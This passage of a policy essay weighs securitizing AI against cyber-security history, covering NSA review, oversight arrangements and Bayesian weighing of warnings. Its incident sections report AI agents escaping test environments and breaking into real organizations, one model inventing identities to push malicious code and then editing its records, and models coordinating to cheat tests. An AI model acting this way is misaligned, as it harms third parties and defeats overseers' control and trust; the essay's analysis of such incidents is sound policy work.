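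The pause is harder to defend than the decision to withhold the method. Its supporters can say that China might steal unfinished work from the companies. Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The two companies cited Goldwasser approvingly, although by several accounts they had already slowed their own research. They also wrote that people come to trust cryptographic systems because those systems survive attempts to break them, but the companies' new safeguards will make it harder for independent cryptographers to use their models to test them.

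A clearance rule would create further problems. AI companies employ many foreigners, who might lose access to research they had done themselves. The government also tried to restrict the export of strong encryption, but ultimately failed in the 1990s. Wheatley reports that the security specialist Christopher Soghoian told Reuters there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

Soghoian also objects that outsiders never know whether the NSA's "sword or the shield", meaning its spies or its defenders, is making the decision. Keeping the decision secret mostly protects the people who made it, although keeping the method secret does protect the public. The NSA has tried to weaken encryption before, and it is unclear whether the vulnerabilities equities process, which covers software flaws, would also cover a mathematical weakness reported by an AI company.

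### More open ways to check AI models

Several existing arrangements give the public more information than the NSA's reviews do.

| Arrangement | Who checks the model | What the public can learn | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA review under the June order | The NSA and other agencies | Almost nothing | Yes, on paper |
| British AI Security Institute | Government scientists | Some results | Yes |
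| Embedded assessors | Outside research groups | Their reports, with redactions | Yes |
| State disclosure laws | Mostly the company itself | The company's safety framework | No |

Government scientists have shown that they can publish useful results without giving attackers a method. In December 2025 the British institute reported that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from around a tenth in early 2024. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests that used a common trick, while American models complied with 8 per cent. CAISI was probably more willing to publish this comparison because it favoured American companies, but the numbers would have been just as safe to publish if they hadn't.

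Embedded assessors are outsiders who work inside an AI company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR and three other groups in November, and it can also ask them to delay publication. Anthropic compared its assessors to bank examiners, though a company can send its assessors away and a bank can't do the same with its examiners. The assessors might be able to reveal that the government had held back a model, if the company did not treat that as confidential.

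Companies can't opt out of state laws. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws would not have forced anyone to disclose the encryption findings. California's definition of an incident covers harm, dangerous loss of control and models that deceive their developers, but the models in that case apparently did what researchers had asked.

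California's law sensibly lets companies remove material from their published safety documents to protect national security, but requires them to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the original for five years. A similar rule would let the NSA withhold the mathematics while publishing how many models it had reviewed and how many it had asked companies to hold back.

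## Where AI risk differs from cyber risk

Anyone who compares AI with cyber security has to ask separately whether the warnings about AI are true and whether presenting AI as a threat to national survival would have good effects. A warning can be true even if the security response to it does harm. The Windows flaw that WannaCry used was a real danger, and the NSA's decision to keep it secret left hospitals exposed for longer. A false warning can also do some good, for example by persuading a hospital to make backups that it later needs after a fire. AI differs from the cyber case in at least six ways, some of which matter for only one of these two questions.

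### Danger from the system itself

People were responsible for every attack in RAND's exercises. A misaligned AI system could cause harm that neither its developer nor any attacker intended, and in 2026 several companies' models did something like this on a small scale.

In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack that Amodei later cited. The company was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off, in an environment it believed was highly isolated. The models got out by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that they then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, apparently to get information they needed for the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other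 third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated this mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the models used weak passwords and services that required no login, and that two of the three organizations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Older models carried on after finding evidence that they were on the open internet, while the newest one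 stopped, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Anthropic saw no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own.

In August, while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, Anthropic noticed that the first search had missed some records and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. However, the company relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage flagged, so one Claude model was checking the work of others.

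The most troubling case came in August from Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran seven models 122 times on a hacking challenge and found 19 actions outside the test's scope, in ten of the runs (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In one sequence, it researched the maintainers of a real open-source program, invented online identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped tests (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

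Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and that talk of rogue AI obscures the people who set up the tests. Her point fits Anthropic's incidents fairly well, since most of those models believed they were attacking practice targets. It fits the British case less well. The British institute had deliberately turned on internet access, so no agent broke out, and some of its prompts were faulty, but some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have finished the task as intended. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing group Apollo Research, pointed out that AI companies still can't prevent such behaviour despite a multibillion-dollar incentive to do so.

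These incidents make it more believable that developers can lose control of their agents. They are much weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, because the agents were working on hacking tasks and did little damage. They also count against a security framing built around foreign enemies. Governments can threaten each other with retaliation, but such threats won't stop a model from using an internet connection that someone left on by mistake. Containment and monitoring, which are ordinary computer security measures, might stop it. If officials describe AI mainly as a race with China, developers will have less time for these measures.

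### Evidence from tests

In the 1990s the public had no way to repeat Eligible Receiver or check what its attackers had achieved. Outside scientists can test an AI model, publish the results and test the next model in the same way. These tests mainly help determine whether the warnings are true, and the results can support or weaken them. For example, a model that repeatedly stopped when it reached a real network would be reassuring.

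Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find the limits of what it can do, so the results may not show how the released version behaves. Testers can also miss incidents, so the number of known incidents is a minimum. For example, OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks that models under test had set up a message board to swap ideas for cheating, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).

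Better evidence is also a reason to be wary of a security framing, because when officials treat a test as a national secret, the people who could check it lose access to it.

### Developers who profit from their warnings

AI developers warn about the product they sell, whereas security companies sold protection against attacks that other people carried out. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in the Associated Press story carried by ABC News that OpenAI has always described its models as dangerous and that investors take this as a sign that the models are powerful.

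A developer's conflict of interest makes its warnings weaker evidence, but it doesn't make them false. It also weakens reports of the incidents less than it weakens forecasts. Hugging Face could have contradicted a false account of the break-in, and admitting that staff overlooked their own models' cheating for weeks is unlikely to impress investors. On the second question, the conflict of interest counts against a security framing, because the government would depend on the same companies for much of its technical advice.

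### How far a warning should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule shows why a warning and a test result deserve different weight. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI agents will cause a national disaster within ten years, and then hears developers warn of one. Suppose also that the developers would have a 90 per cent chance of giving this warning if the danger were real, and a 60 per cent chance if it were not, because warnings attract investors and attention. The warning is then 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real as it is if the danger is not.

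In a hypothetical set of 1,000 worlds, 100 face the danger and 900 don't. Developers give the warning in 90 of the 100 worlds that face the danger and in 540 of the 900 that don't. Only 90 of the 630 worlds with a warning face the danger, so hearing the warning should raise a listener's estimate from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent.

Now suppose the person hears no warning, but outside scientists publish a test in which agents repeatedly evade control. If that result has a 60 per cent chance when the danger is real and a 10 per cent chance when it isn't, it occurs in 60 of the 100 worlds where the danger is real and 90 of the 900 where it isn't. The person's estimate should therefore rise to 60 out of 150, or 40 per cent.

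The general rule uses odds:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the danger is real

A chance of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 1 to 6, or 14 per cent, while multiplying them by 6 instead gives 2 to 3, or 40 per cent.

The failed cyber warnings mostly affect the 1.5, which is how many times more likely developers are to give the warning if the danger is real than if it isn't. Officials predicted a cyber Pearl Harbor for decades without one arriving, which suggests that people with something to gain give such warnings whether or not a disaster is close. Someone persuaded by that record might lower the 1.5 to 1.1, and the AI warning would then raise the estimate only from 10 to 11 per cent. At exactly 1, the estimate would stay at 10 per cent. It would fall below 10 only if developers were more likely to give the warning when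 there was no danger, which is hard to believe. So the cyber record is a good reason to give little weight to AI warnings, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. It also has no effect on the test result.

The starting estimate should be lower, however, if the cyber warnings failed for a reason that also applies to AI. Maschmeyer argues that hackers struggle to do large, controlled damage, which applies to AI-driven blackouts but not to a virus designed with AI's help. If this argument halved the starting estimate from 10 to 5 per cent, the same test result would raise the estimate to 24 per cent instead of 40.

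All these numbers are invented, and people disagree about the real ones. Mitchell would presumably expect a capable agent to behave as those in the 2026 incidents did whether or not a disaster was coming, which would put the figure for those incidents close to 1. Hobbhahn's argument implies a higher figure. The figure for Anthropic's four break-ins is probably well below six, because the models had wrong information about where they were. The British test deserves more weight. Secrecy also lowers the figure. When an official describes a classified test, as Senator Warner did with Mythos, the audience has only the official's word, which may be little better as evidence than any other warning.

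### A few developers and their suppliers

Millions of organizations run networks, and Panetta could not make all of them install basic protections. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Most of these companies rely on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures, and TSMC's most advanced production lines need machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make.

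This makes government control more practical, because inspectors can visit five companies more easily than every waterworks in the country, but it has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. The United States has already used the chip supply for such control by restricting exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) describes the restrictions as a successful securitization of what had been ordinary trade.

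Because there are so few companies, officials can also easily reach private understandings with them instead of passing laws, as seems to have happened with the encryption research. Controlling the leading developers does little about models that are already public. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, restricting the newest models mainly gives everyone else time to prepare.

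### Harm that nobody can undo

Countries have recovered from every cyberattack so far, although some attacks did permanent harm, including to patients. Ukraine restored its electricity, for example, and Estonia restored its websites. Humanity could not recover from extinction or from a permanent loss of control to AI systems. The 2026 incidents were far less severe than this, and Anthropic found no evidence that its models' break-ins caused lasting harm.

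Permanence doesn't make a disaster more likely, so this difference affects only the response. It favours acting early, because governments can write new rules after a pipeline shutdown but not after an extinction. It also makes a security framing more dangerous, because a large enough imagined loss can seem to justify any measure, however unlikely the loss. Emergency powers can also be hard to undo. For example, collection under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. Precautions that expire unless legislators renew them would reduce that danger without making governments wait for a disaster.

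### The speed of change

AI models improve so quickly that a reassuring test result can be out of date within months. The cyber record is therefore a weaker guide to AI than it would be to another slow-moving technology. Speed is also the usual argument for emergency powers, since developers may release several new models before legislators can pass a law. But a threshold that officials set in secret may be useless a year later, and no outsiders would be able to point this out.

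Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people confuse the speed of invention with the speed of use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes can kill. But in *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky find that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core operations of American critical infrastructure, faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

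Slow adoption also protects people only from accidents with AI they use themselves. Criminals can still use AI to attack a hospital that refuses to buy it.

### Arguments over a security framing

Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that a security framing makes AI less safe. They say talk of an arms race with China and of existential risk has let AI companies decide how much danger everyone else must accept. They contrast this with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, held that experts in a democracy should estimate a risk and let society decide whether to accept it. He proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people. Industrial standards set similar numerical limits on equipment failures. At the strictest level, a safety device may fail no more than once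 in every 10,000 times it is needed.

AI companies promise that their models won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving a probability. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that armed forces will accept such promises and choose targets with AI that would fail their normal safety tests. Civilian standards might then fall too, because military and civilian standards influence each other.

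Traditional safety engineering is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because it judges a system in a particular use, and such a model has no single use. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, before deployment, so a careful check of how well they guided a drone or translated intercepted messages could have missed the problem. Khlaaf and Myers West also called the danger from models' own behaviour speculative, which was easier to defend in April 2025 than after the summer of 2026. And a security framing doesn't always lower standards, since engineers developed the nuclear limits during an arms race. Khlaaf and Myers West are still right to demand a number. The British institute found unauthorized actions in 8 per cent of its runs, and no government has said what rate would be acceptable.

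Max focuses on why security framings of AI succeed. People think about distant things in abstract terms and about familiar things in detail. Few people have ever seen a rival country's military AI, so when officials describe it as a threat to civilization, most listeners have no experience to judge the claim by. People who use a commercial chatbot every day know its mistakes and are harder to frighten. Governments can also create this distance by classifying AI research, which makes later warnings easier to accept. If Max is right, the most abstract warnings about artificial general intelligence will meet the least resistance, whether or not they are justified.

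That is plausible, but Max doesn't test it, and AI researchers seem to be a counterexample. They know the models better than almost anyone, yet in the 2024 survey between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Their experience is with present systems, not the ones they fear, but it hasn't stopped many of them from taking the danger seriously. Experience can also support a warning, as it would for the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive.

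Kapoor and colleagues want to put resilience at the centre of AI policy. They consider AI transformative but expect organizations to change more slowly than the models do. They regard alignment as only one of many defences and criticize both the industry and its fiercest opponents for assuming that everything depends on how capable the models become. Resilience has a good record in cyber security, where Ukraine's hand-operated breakers limited a blackout that other defences had failed to prevent. It also helps against accidents, criminals and foreign states alike, so it doesn't require agreement on which is the main threat.

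But resilience only helps people who survive the initial disaster. It is a good response to a power cut, but anyone who thinks extinction is at all likely will also want some control over the models. Resilience is hard to fund, too. Hospitals and water companies neglected cheap precautions through decades of cyber warnings, and the American agency that is supposed to help them has been shrinking.

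Others think only governments can restrain AI developers. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), told the Associated Press that the Hugging Face attack was a "warning shot" against making models smarter, and that stopping would probably require global collaboration. A company that stops alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and no company can force its foreign rivals to stop.

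A related argument concerns the theft of a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that start-ups could not keep such secrets from Chinese intelligence and that the American government would have to take charge of the most advanced work. A RAND study that year listed 38 ways to steal weights and concluded that companies would have to invest far more to stop the most capable states.

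Governments are not reliable guardians either. The NSA lost its own hacking tools to the Shadow Brokers, and a government that controlled the best models would be tempted to use them against its rivals. Even if government action is needed, it does not necessarily require emergency powers. The European Union made its product security rules compulsory through ordinary legislation. Intelligence agencies can help most with theft, because they know how foreign spies work, but they can warn a company about a spy without secretly deciding which models it may release.
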